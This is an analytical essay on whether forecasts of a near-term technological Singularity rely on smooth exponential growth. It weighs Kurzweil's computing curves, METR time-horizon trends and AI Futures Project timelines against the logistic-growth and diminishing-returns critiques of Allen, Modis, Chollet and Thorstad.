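# Does a near-term Singularity depend on smooth exponential growth? The extrapolation and what could interrupt it

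## What the forecasts extrapolate

The technological Singularity is a predicted period in which technology changes too fast for people to foresee or control. Most writers on the subject expect machine intelligence to cause it. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) cites an early use of the word from 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave 2021 as the date of the Singularity in a 1996 essay that he has since marked obsolete. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030.

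Many forecasts of a near-term Singularity start with a quantity that has grown exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. The forecaster extends the curve to find the year when the quantity reaches a level that seems sufficient for a thinking machine. Critics answer that this date holds only if growth stays smooth, and that a recession, a funding cut or slower research would delay or prevent the Singularity. The strength of this objection depends on what the forecaster means by the Singularity and which quantity they extend.

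### Three meanings of "Singularity"

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of the term and sorted most of the discussion into three groups: accelerating change, a limit to prediction, and an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2007) had already made the same division in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separating a modest core claim from a strong claim in each group.

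Kurzweil's thesis of accelerating change holds that each generation of technology helps to make the next, so progress speeds up. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the rate of progress doubles about every decade. The strong form of the thesis, as Yudkowsky describes it, adds that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so one can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. However, no point on an exponential curve is special, because its percentage growth is the same everywhere and how steep it looks depends on the scale of the graph. Kurzweil grants this, describing the Singularity as a nearly vertical phase of growth with finite rates and no mathematical rupture. Forecasters can therefore get a date from the curve only by choosing a level for it to reach.

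*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines the Singularity as the point at which minds greater than human ones begin to drive events and "our models must be discarded". This is a claim about the limits of human foresight, and it would hold even if such minds arrived after a century of stagnation. But Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he based those dates largely on the "amazingly steady curve" of computer hardware over the preceding decades.

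The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so this machine could design a better one, and so on. Chalmers rewrote the argument in steps: there will be human-level AI, then AI more intelligent than any human, then AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The steps include no growth curve, only loose intervals of "within centuries" for human-level AI and "within decades" for each step after it. The argument is therefore about what follows once the right kind of machine exists, and a date for that machine has to come from another source.

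Accelerating change is the only one of the three ideas that can be used by itself to predict a date, and only if the trend is steady. With Vinge's and Good's ideas, a trend can help date the arrival of the first smarter-than-human machine, but nothing after it. Yudkowsky points out that the strong claims contradict one another beyond that point. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) past that point to 2099 assumes that the new minds will neither speed up progress nor make it unpredictable.

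### The forecast as an argument

Written out, the extrapolation has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A quantity, such as the computation that a dollar buys, has grown exponentially for decades.
2. It will go on growing at that rate until it reaches a certain level.
3. That level suffices for machine intelligence equal to a human's or greater.
4. Therefore machine intelligence arrives in year X, when the curve reaches the level.

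To get from machine intelligence to a Singularity takes one more step, and for that most authors turn to something like Good's argument.

If the quantity now stands at Q and doubles every D years, the forecast puts it at level L in D × log₂(L/Q) years. Kurzweil uses the same method, but with a curve on which the growth rate also rises. He estimated that one human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computation around 2023 and the capacity of ten billion brains around 2049.

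Because of the logarithm, an error in the required computing power has a small effect on the date. A requirement a thousand times higher adds about ten doublings, which is ten years if computing power doubles every year. Kurzweil relies on this when he writes that estimates of brain capacity can be wrong by orders of magnitude and move the date by relatively few years. Larger errors can still move it by decades. Vinge describes a workshop in August 1992 at which some participants put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assume, which could leave the machines ten orders of magnitude short. With a doubling time of two years, the first estimate puts hardware parity in about 2012 and the second in about 2058. The wait is also proportional to the doubling time D, so doubling D doubles the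 wait.

A certain level of hardware capacity may not be enough, and Kurzweil does not claim that it is. He calls it "necessary but not sufficient" and expects the software to come from scanning and copying the brain, helped by scanners that also improve exponentially. His forecast therefore depends on two extrapolations, one for hardware and one for brain scanning. Chalmers doubts this approach because he thinks the history of AI suggests that the main bottleneck is finding the right algorithms, which would make hardware growth a poor guide to the date.

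Critics who point to recessions and funding cuts are challenging premise 2, that growth will continue. They are right that the conclusion loses its support if a fall in investment keeps the quantity from reaching the required level by year X. But premise 2 is stronger than the argument requires, because growth doesn't have to be smooth. A dip doesn't change the date if later growth makes up the lost doublings in time. If it doesn't, the forecast fails, though the event may still come later than forecast or by a route that doesn't depend on that quantity.

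Vinge allowed that this premise might fail. He wrote that if the Singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the growing complexity of chip design. Chalmers protects his argument with the proviso "absent defeaters". Defeaters are anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. He says a shortage of resources might count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there, so a long recession would be hard to classify. The proviso makes the argument hard to refute by pointing to an interruption, but it also keeps the argument from giving a year.

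### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Premise 2 assumes a particular shape as well as continued growth. Two other shapes matter in this debate. Hyperbolic growth has doubling times that shrink, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth, or an S-curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Sandberg writes it as

dX/dt = r(K − X)X,

where X might be the stock of knowledge, K the total of what anyone can know and r a constant. While X is small the bracket hardly changes and X grows exponentially; as X approaches K the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth dies away. The curve stops speeding up at half the ceiling, its inflection point.

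All three curves in the table start at 1 and first double after two years. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 4.0 |
| 8 | 16 | – | 14 |
| 12 | 64 | – | 41 |
| 16 | 256 | – | 74 |
| 20 | 1,024 | – | 92 |

If machine intelligence requires a level of 1,000, the exponential curve reaches it in year 20, the hyperbolic curve reaches it just before year 4, and the logistic curve never does. In year 4, the exponential and logistic values differ by only about one per cent. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a Stanford student project, uses this similarity to object to Kurzweil. It cites the physicist Theodore Modis, who collected cases of seemingly exponential growth that turned out to follow an S-curve. This objection differs from the one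 about recessions because a logistic curve flattens without any outside shock.

The hyperbolic column corresponds to what Chalmers calls the "speed explosion". Suppose that machines at human level design processors and need two years of work to double computing speed. At double speed they do the next two years' work in one calendar year, and the round after that takes six months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + … add up to four years, when speed would become infinite. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule this out, and Sandberg treats such end points as a sign that some other process must take over before the date arrives. World population is an example. According to *Mathematical models of progress*, an online essay, a hyperbolic formula that becomes infinite in 2026 fits the population data decently until 1960. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) reports that falling fertility was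 breaking the trend long before 2026.

The shapes are easier to tell apart on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where an exponential is a straight line, a hyperbolic curve bends upwards and a logistic curve flattens out. But an upward bend doesn't show whether the faster growth will last. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* observes that faster-than-exponential growth in financial markets usually marks a bubble, in which investors buy because others are buying, and only seldom a lasting move to a higher growth rate. The essay predicted that mainstream investors would pour money into AI once its abilities passed some threshold, but left open whether the resulting bend would be a bubble or a lasting change.

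### The quantities behind the curves

Kurzweil extrapolates price-performance, the amount of computation one dollar buys, rather than the number of transistors on a chip, which he expected to stop growing by 2019 while other kinds of circuit kept price-performance rising. His model also includes a trend in spending. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V the computing power per dollar and N the spending on computing. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to N × V, so the percentage growth rate of W is proportional to N. Constant spending gives an ordinary exponential, and halving the spending would halve the growth rate. Kurzweil assumes that spending rises exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise. In his model, a smooth price-performance curve therefore requires a smooth spending curve.

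Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, depends on money even more directly, because it equals the developer's spending on computation multiplied by price-performance. If price-performance doubles every two years and spending doubles every year, training compute doubles every eight months. If spending then stops rising but chips keep improving at the same rate, the doubling time lengthens to two years.

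Better methods can also achieve the same capability with less computation, which is called algorithmic progress. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, mentions sorting as an example. Sorting a million items by comparing each one with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons, while merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, takes about 20 million. This gain requires no change in hardware, so a hardware curve would not show it.

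Some forecasters extrapolate research output, such as the number of papers, patents or discoveries. Growth in these counts does not guarantee growth in what the research achieves. Moravec first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, then called this "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect. Sandberg adds that if the number of useful facts is finite, each new one becomes harder to find. The number of papers could therefore keep doubling at a steady rate while improvement in computers slows.

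AI capability, meaning what a system can do, is the closest of these quantities to what the forecast is about and the hardest to measure on a scale. The choice of scale can determine the shape of the curve. In one of Sandberg's models, machine intelligence rises along a straight line, but observers barely notice differences below the human range, so they see a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump. A more recent measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. If a model succeeds at half of the programming tasks that take a skilled programmer one hour, and at fewer of the longer ones, its 50% time horizon is one hour. The evaluation organisation METR publishes the best-known series of such measurements. A forecaster who extends this series does not have to guess how much hardware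 equals a brain, but still has to say how long a horizon is enough, whether a week, a year or a whole research career. The forecaster also cannot derive the horizon's growth from that of training compute alone, because the horizon also depends on algorithms, training data and the tasks in the test.

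## The case that exponential growth outlasts interruptions

Kurzweil accepts that firms fail, research programmes lose funding and economies fall into recession, but he thinks such events have little effect on the long-run growth of computing. He therefore doesn't expect them to change the date of the Singularity by much. He calls this pattern of growth the law of accelerating returns, which he set out in a 2001 essay and developed in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He kept its two best-known dates, 2029 and 2045, in a 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

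### The feedback behind the law

Kurzweil derives the law from two feedback loops. In the first, engineers use one generation of technology to build the next. They drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2005, Kurzweil writes, they designed new computers using existing ones, which worked out many of the details, and automated factories built the machines.

In the second loop, people buy more computing as it gets cheaper, which gives the industry more to spend on research. The price of a bit of memory halved every 1.5 years, but the number of bits manufacturers shipped doubled every 1.1 years. Sales therefore rose, and the semiconductor industry's revenue grew by 18 per cent a year from 1958 to 2002.

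The standard objection is that exponential growth eventually exhausts its resources, as rabbits in a new habitat run out of food. Kurzweil replies that technology draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded". One is the growing stock of tools left by earlier technology. The other is the variety of human ideas and market conditions, which keeps supplying new things to try. He grants that matter and energy limit computation, but does not expect anyone to come near that limit this century.

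### Five kinds of computer on one curve

Kurzweil's law allows for individual technologies reaching their limits. He calls a method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip, a "paradigm", and each paradigm follows an S-curve. As its gains shrink, research money moves to alternatives, and by the time it nears its limit, a successor is usually on sale in some small market. Over a long enough period, a chain of these S-curves looks like one unbroken exponential. For example, engineers in the 1950s shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. By about 1960, transistors were selling in portable radios, and from there they moved into computers.

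His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It shows how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The machines belong to five paradigms.

| Paradigm | One of Kurzweil's examples |
|---|---|
| Electromechanical | calculators for the 1890 US census |
| Relays | the British wartime codebreaking machine "Robinson" |
| Vacuum tubes | the computer with which CBS predicted Eisenhower's election |
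| Discrete transistors | machines used in the first space launches |
| Integrated circuits | the personal computer on which he dictated the essay |

The price-performance of computing doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law describes only the fifth computing paradigm, integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected a sixth, three-dimensional molecular circuits, to take over before 2020.

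The length of the record also helps Kurzweil answer critics who call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chip makers publish a road map and organize their research to meet it, so the trend might last only as long as the industry chooses to pay for it. But the curve was rising long before there was a road map, and Kurzweil finds similar curves in fields where nobody was aiming for one. This is good evidence that growth doesn't need a central plan, but weaker evidence that the next paradigm will arrive on time, because the chart contains only four transitions between paradigms.

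### Why a recession should leave the curve alone

A speaker at *Transcendent Man LIVE*, a public conversation with Kurzweil, pointed out that the computing curve continued through both world wars, the Cold War and the Great Depression, and came "unscathed through the recent recession". *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a blog post by a supporter, calls the pace of innovation "exogenous to the economy", meaning that economic conditions don't affect it. Kurzweil can't make that claim, because in his own model the growth of computing depends on how much people spend on it.

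He makes a separate claim about the whole economy. In the 2005 book he calls the Great Depression "only a minor blip" in the growth of US output. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), adds that after each recession the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been without one. Even if output recovered fully, computing could still have lost time, so the two claims need separate evidence.

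Kurzweil attributes the curve's steadiness to the combined effect of tens of thousands of competing projects, each with its own economic justification. He calls it remarkable that such chaotic competition produces such smooth trends. In an interview, Kurzweil (2006) said that some things are hard to predict, but that he could say what a given amount of computing would cost in 2010 and would probably be right.

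This averaging argument holds as long as the projects succeed and fail independently. Suppose there are 10,000 projects, and the yearly progress of each has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. If they are independent, the standard deviation of their average is only half a point. But if the correlation between any two projects is just 0.1, it is about 16 points, and adding more projects hardly lowers it. Averaging can therefore explain why the curve stays smooth through a bankruptcy or a cancelled programme, which are close to independent events, but not why it would stay smooth through a depression, which hits most projects in the same year.

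Kurzweil argues that competition keeps growth going through downturns. In bad years as well as good ones, a company that stops improving its machines loses customers to one that continues, and he writes that "we would have to repeal capitalism" to stop the process. He notes that US venture deals in high technology came to less than $30 million in 1974 and almost a hundred times as much even in the downturn of 2000–2003. This comparison shows that a quarter of a century of growth outweighed one slump, but not that growth continued during the slump.

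His model of computing, in which the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to spending, doesn't return knowledge to its original path after an interruption either. Suppose steady spending halves for two years and then returns to its old level. Knowledge grows at half speed for those two years, then resumes its old growth rate, one year behind the original path. For knowledge to catch up, spending would have to rise above its old level for a while.

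Kurzweil also expected interruptions to be small. In January 2001 he wrote that better information and more transparent markets would make recessions "shallow and short lived". The 2008 financial crisis brought the deepest US recession since the 1930s. This weakens his economic prediction more than his prediction of exponential growth, but it means the case can't rest on recessions being mild.

### The charge of selective data

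A curve can look smooth because someone picked the points that fit. Kurzweil's sources for the chart *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* partly answer this concern, since they are mostly chronologies, museum pages and histories of computing that other people compiled, along with data from Moravec. *Transcending Moore's Law* describes each point as the best price-performance of its day, which would be a fair rule for leaving out weaker machines, but Kurzweil himself describes them more loosely as "famous" machines.

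His other defence is that the same pattern appears in many measures, including the price of memory, the number of transistors in Intel's processors and the speed of communications. He also checks it against his own experience. In 1967 he used an IBM 7094 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a machine that cost millions of dollars. His $2,000 computer of 2004 cost about eight million times less per instruction per second, so the computing power a dollar could buy had doubled roughly every year and a half. He argues that counting extra memory, disk space and better software would shorten the doubling time further. Growth is exponential in all these comparisons, but the doubling time, which a forecast needs, depends on what one counts.

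Bias aside, the chart's data are too coarse to show whether a particular war or slump slowed computing. If it plots the best machine so far, the line can stall but can't fall. Forty-nine machines in a century is about one every two years, so a short stall can go unseen between two points. The vertical scale also covers more than fourteen powers of ten. With a doubling time of three years, a three-year halt would leave the line a factor of two below trend, which is about two per cent of the chart's height.

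Selection is a more serious problem for another of Kurzweil's charts, which plots the time between key events in evolution and technology. In 2005 a blogger at *Washington Monthly* complained that it "cheats" by stopping about thirty years before the present. When the blogger extended the line to 2005, it implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil's book also plots events from fifteen lists by other people, which answers the suspicion that he picked convenient events, but not the complaint about where the chart stops. His forecast of computing power doesn't use these events, so the criticism doesn't affect it.

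### From the curve to 2029 and 2045

To get dates, Kurzweil fits a formula to the computing chart. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the formula in the appendix is

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

This gives 10⁻⁵ calculations per second in 1900 and about 10¹⁶ in 2023. By 2005 Kurzweil had halved his estimate of the brain's computing capacity from 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second to 10¹⁶, which he thought was enough to reproduce what every region of the brain does. Simulating each neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹. The table uses the same formula with different estimates.

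| Calculations per second needed for one brain | Year in which $1,000 buys them |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2013 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2020 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil's estimate) | 2023 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2026 |
| 10¹⁹ (detailed simulation) | 2031–32 |

A tenfold error moves the date by about three years, and a thousandfold error moves it by nine or ten. The shifts are small because the formula has computing power doubling every eleven months by 2023. With a fixed doubling time of two years, a thousandfold error would move the date by twenty years. Errors therefore have little effect on Kurzweil's date only if computing power grows as he predicts, which his critics question.

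Computing has fallen behind the formula. Kurzweil has since put a recent Nvidia chip at half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. The formula predicted that level for about 2019.

Kurzweil sets a date later than 2023 for thinking machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical essay, quotes his claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". The years between 2023 and 2029 leave time to develop the software. The table doesn't cover errors in the software part of the forecast, which Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen attacked.

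Kurzweil predicts that by merging with machines, people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold in 2045. One can derive a number of that size from the appendix. By its formula, $1,000 buys the capacity of the whole human race, or ten billion brains, in 2049. The appendix puts yearly spending on computation at about $1 trillion, a billion times as much, which would buy the capacity of a billion human races. To buy that much in 2045, yearly spending would have to reach about $40 trillion by the same formula, growing nearly 10 per cent a year from 2005. The semiconductor industry had grown faster than that for decades, but the 2045 date depends on spending continuing to rise.

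### Extending measured capability instead of hardware

Forecasters now more often extrapolate from a record of what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, measured 11 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. It found that their 50% time horizon, the human working time needed for software tasks that a model completes half the time, had doubled about every seven months. The paper extended this trend to tasks of 167 hours, or one working month, partly because a new employee often needs about a month to become useful. The trend reaches that length in mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, or in about 2027 if the faster growth of 2024–2025 continues.

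They also worked out how different errors would affect the date. OpenAI's model o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a month. At 218 days per doubling, reaching a month would take 4.8 years from o1's release. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, the wait would be one doubling, or 0.6 years, longer. If each doubling took twice as long, the wait would double to 9.6 years. As with Kurzweil's brain estimate, an error in the starting level matters much less than a change in the growth rate.

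The two-year interval accounts for noise in the data and the choice of method, but not for future changes in the trend, which Kwa and colleagues considered the larger source of uncertainty. They were more cautious than Kurzweil about investment. The computation used to train the most impressive language models had risen at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and they were unsure that developers could increase it by many more factors of ten within five years. They expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, though more work on algorithms would partly compensate. They also expected AI to take over some AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed the trend up.

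More recent forecasts assume faster growth. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the doubling time at roughly four months. Its models could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, 90-minute tasks a year later, and 12-hour tasks a year after that. At that rate, 12 hours becomes two working weeks after about eleven more months, which fits Anthropic's statement that AI could do tasks lasting weeks in 2027 if the trend holds. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's series to a full working year of 2,000 hours, also on the condition that the trend holds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and questions the plot.

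Anthropic says the trend could break if chips or grid capacity ran short, or if a sudden loss of compute or electricity slowed progress and made further investment more expensive. It thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, which has not yet bent. That is a reasonable argument against gradual flattening, though Anthropic sells the systems it is measuring. It is a weak argument against a sudden shock, because a loss of electricity or investment might not show up in test scores beforehand.

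The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster progress on METR's measure and the rapid commercial growth of coding agents, which are programs that do programming tasks on their own.

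By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it, and that the gain doubles every five months. He puts an automated coder at a twentyfold speed-up, a gain of 19. Reaching that would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028.

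All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be. The same people chose the inputs, and they admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. The methods also use one model with shared assumptions about the growth of compute, so a collapse in data-centre construction would undermine all three. The model can simulate slower growth in data centres, but the group's headline forecasts are for a world in which AI advances "as fast as is technically feasible", so they leave out the chance that a government slows development.

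Kurzweil's averaging argument supports these forecasts less than it supports his own. The models that METR tested in 2025 span about six years and came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas his chart covers a century and dozens of manufacturers. Some averaging remains, because better algorithms can make up for scarce chips and a rival can continue when one laboratory stops. But with so few developers, a single decision to cut spending can remove much of the effort behind the curve.

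## The case that growth slows by itself

Some critics of Kurzweil think growth would slow even if nobody cut spending, because each advance is harder to make than the one before. If they are right, a trend stays exponential only if the effort behind it keeps growing, so the forecast fails if funding merely levels off.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who had founded a large brain research institute, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued from brain science in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They focused mainly on the software that a thinking machine needs in addition to fast hardware. AI Impacts' outline of the argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, lists three ways to get this software: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

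They thought a "complexity brake" slows the first approach. The more deeply researchers study a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to describe it, and the more they have to extend their theories. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reprints a passage in which they observed that neuroscientists find more variation among neurons the closer they look. Copying a brain doesn't avoid the problem, because a scan shows where the parts are but not how they behave together. Likewise, a full diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight.

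Allen and Greaves saw little sign in the AI of 2011 of progress toward building a mind from scratch. A program that played excellent chess couldn't apply that skill to any other game. The best programs for medical diagnosis contained detailed information about the body but couldn't infer that a tightrope walker must have good balance.

Allen and Greaves also argued that scientific breakthroughs come irregularly, which is a separate objection from the complexity brake. If progress is irregular, nobody can predict when the Singularity will come, and it might come early as well as late. Only the brake gives a reason to expect it late, and they supported the brake with examples rather than measurements. AI Impacts concluded that their article gives too little support to judge whether progress is too slow, and that settling the question would take comparable measures of progress in brain science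 and AI.

Kurzweil (2011) answered a week later in *Kurzweil responds*. He complained that Allen cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of the 2005 book. He also argued that the brain's design can't be as complex as Allen and Greaves suppose, because it has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome holds about 50 million bytes of design information after removing repetition, and that roughly half of that concerns the brain. He attributed the rest of the brain's complexity to the same patterns repeating many times and to learning, which machines can do too.

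To show that software improves too, Kurzweil cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, a speedup of about 43 million times. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

The genome argument limits the length needed to describe the brain's design, but not the time scientists will need to work that design out. A short set of rules can produce behaviour that nobody can predict by reading the rules. The planning problem is better evidence, because it shows that algorithms can improve faster than chips. But it is a single favourable case, and Kurzweil gave no comparable figure for AI or neuroscience.

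### An S-curve behind every exponential

The physicist Theodore Modis supplied much of the data on historical milestones in Kurzweil's 2005 book, but he believes that every exponential in nature turns out to be the early part of a logistic curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he tried to work out how much growth remains once a trend begins to look explosive.

He compares a logistic curve with the exponential it resembles at the start. When the logistic curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential is 1/(1 − p) times as high.

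| Share of the ceiling reached | How far the exponential is above the logistic curve | Growth left before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 10 times |
| 13% | 15% | about 8 times |
| 25% | 33% | 4 times |
| 50% | 100% | 2 times |

Modis thinks that a 15 per cent departure from an exponential is hard to overlook, so a trend that still looks exponential has reached at most 13 per cent of its ceiling. Modis (2011) sets a lower limit in *There Will Be No Singularity* by comparing growth to that of a tree. A seedling at less than a tenth of its final height can still be eaten by rabbits, and he thinks a process at that stage can't seriously affect society. From these two limits he concludes that any trend that now looks explosive will grow by another factor of seven to ten and then stop. He can't think of a process for which that much further growth would be alarming.

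The upper limit follows from arithmetic, but the lower one rests on an analogy, and computing is a counterexample. Computers had already changed banking, science and office work by 1992, so the seedling rule would have put that year's chips within a factor of ten of their ceiling. With a doubling every two years, chips had about 30,000 times as many transistors by 2022.

Modis's forecasts also set some ceilings too low. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors in a processor to double at most three more times. Intel's largest processor that year had about three billion, so his ceiling was about 25 billion. According to Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the best circuit of 2022 had 114 billion. The comparison is rough, because Modis counted only Intel's processors, but the gap is large. Modis also predicted that Internet use outside the United States and the European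 Union would rise from 18 per cent to a temporary ceiling of 33 per cent within ten years. By 2022, according to the International Telecommunication Union, about two-thirds of the world's population was online. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), which discusses his work on Internet adoption, argues that belief in S-curves needs the same scrutiny as belief in exponentials.

He did better with historical milestones, such as major inventions. He extended their exponential trend and calculated that 2025 alone should bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century, but nothing like that happened. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) sets out his logistic fit, in which the curve was half complete in 1990, so change would have been fastest around then. But the result depends on which events count as milestones.

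Kurzweil's main answer to Modis is that a new S-curve starts as the old one flattens. Modis agrees that S-curves follow one another, but says that periods of slow growth separate them and that the whole chain lies within a larger S-curve, which also flattens. In one of his examples, total US oil production grew exponentially until about 1951 and then fell behind the exponential trend. Yearly output peaked in 1970, and shale drilling took it past that peak in 2018. This supports Kurzweil, because a new technology restarted growth, but also Modis, because it took nearly half a century. A gap that long in computing would ruin a forecast for 2045, though Kurzweil's chart of computing shows no such gap between paradigms.

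### Growing effort, steady progress

Modis identifies a pattern but doesn't explain why research slows down. In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2012) proposed a cause, arguing that science advances at a roughly constant pace although the effort behind it grows exponentially. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and rose about tenfold in 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet he saw no more progress in physics between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He also said that computers had become a million times faster since 1960, while algorithms had become only a few times better. He dismissed the exponential growth in papers and patents as a sign of how many people work in a field.

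His explanation is that the first people in a field make the discoveries that are valuable and easy. He tested this by simulating a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random value and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each has 100 units of effort to spend on the best discoveries left. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher makes discoveries with a total value of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

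These three figures don't show the exponential decline that Chollet describes. The second researcher achieves 61 per cent less than the first, while the third achieves only 21 per cent less than the second. Chollet also assumes that the pool of discoveries is finite, so it must eventually run out. He acknowledges that with an endless supply, progress would be proportional to effort. He answers the objection that new fields open up by saying that the discoveries which open them also get harder to make. He offers no data, and writes that he had no time to collect any.

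He then applied the idea to an AI that rewrites its own code. Each discovery makes the AI faster, but the value of discoveries shrinks by a constant factor each time. The values therefore add up to a finite total, and the AI's speed levels off. After that it makes discoveries at a steady rate, but they keep losing value, so progress fades towards zero. This result depends on how he links speed to knowledge. If each discovery instead multiplied the AI's speed by a larger factor than the one by which discoveries lose value, progress would accelerate. Even in his version, progress can look exponential for a while if enough big discoveries remain.

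Recessions and funding cuts matter more in Chollet's account than in Kurzweil's. If science needs exponentially growing resources to keep a steady pace, it slows as soon as those resources stop growing, even if nobody cuts them.

### How strong a claim needs how much evidence

The philosopher David Thorstad brings several of these arguments together in a 2024 paper that criticizes the idea of an intelligence explosion rather than Kurzweil's curve. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt that they would then improve themselves until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

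His first argument is that an improbable claim needs strong evidence. To show how strong this claim is, Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He argues that it isn't enough to show that such growth is possible or that some facts point towards it. Rapid growth often stops, as it did with world population.

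Readers objected in the comments on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that condenses the paper. One cited a 2020 study by David Roodman which suggests that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run. On that view, more such growth would only continue an old pattern. This lowers the burden of proof somewhat, though the hyperbolic formula for population also fit a long stretch of history before it failed.

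Another reader asked why the growth has to last, since a few days of it might be enough. Thorstad answered that without sustained growth, the result would resemble the rise in population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents and lose control of events. The two were using different definitions of the Singularity. Vinge's only requires machines to pass human intelligence, so a short burst of growth could be enough. Thorstad's demand for sustained growth is reasonable for Chalmers's last step, which takes machines far beyond any human.

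### What it took to keep Moore's law going

The second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish to catch go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty US-approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

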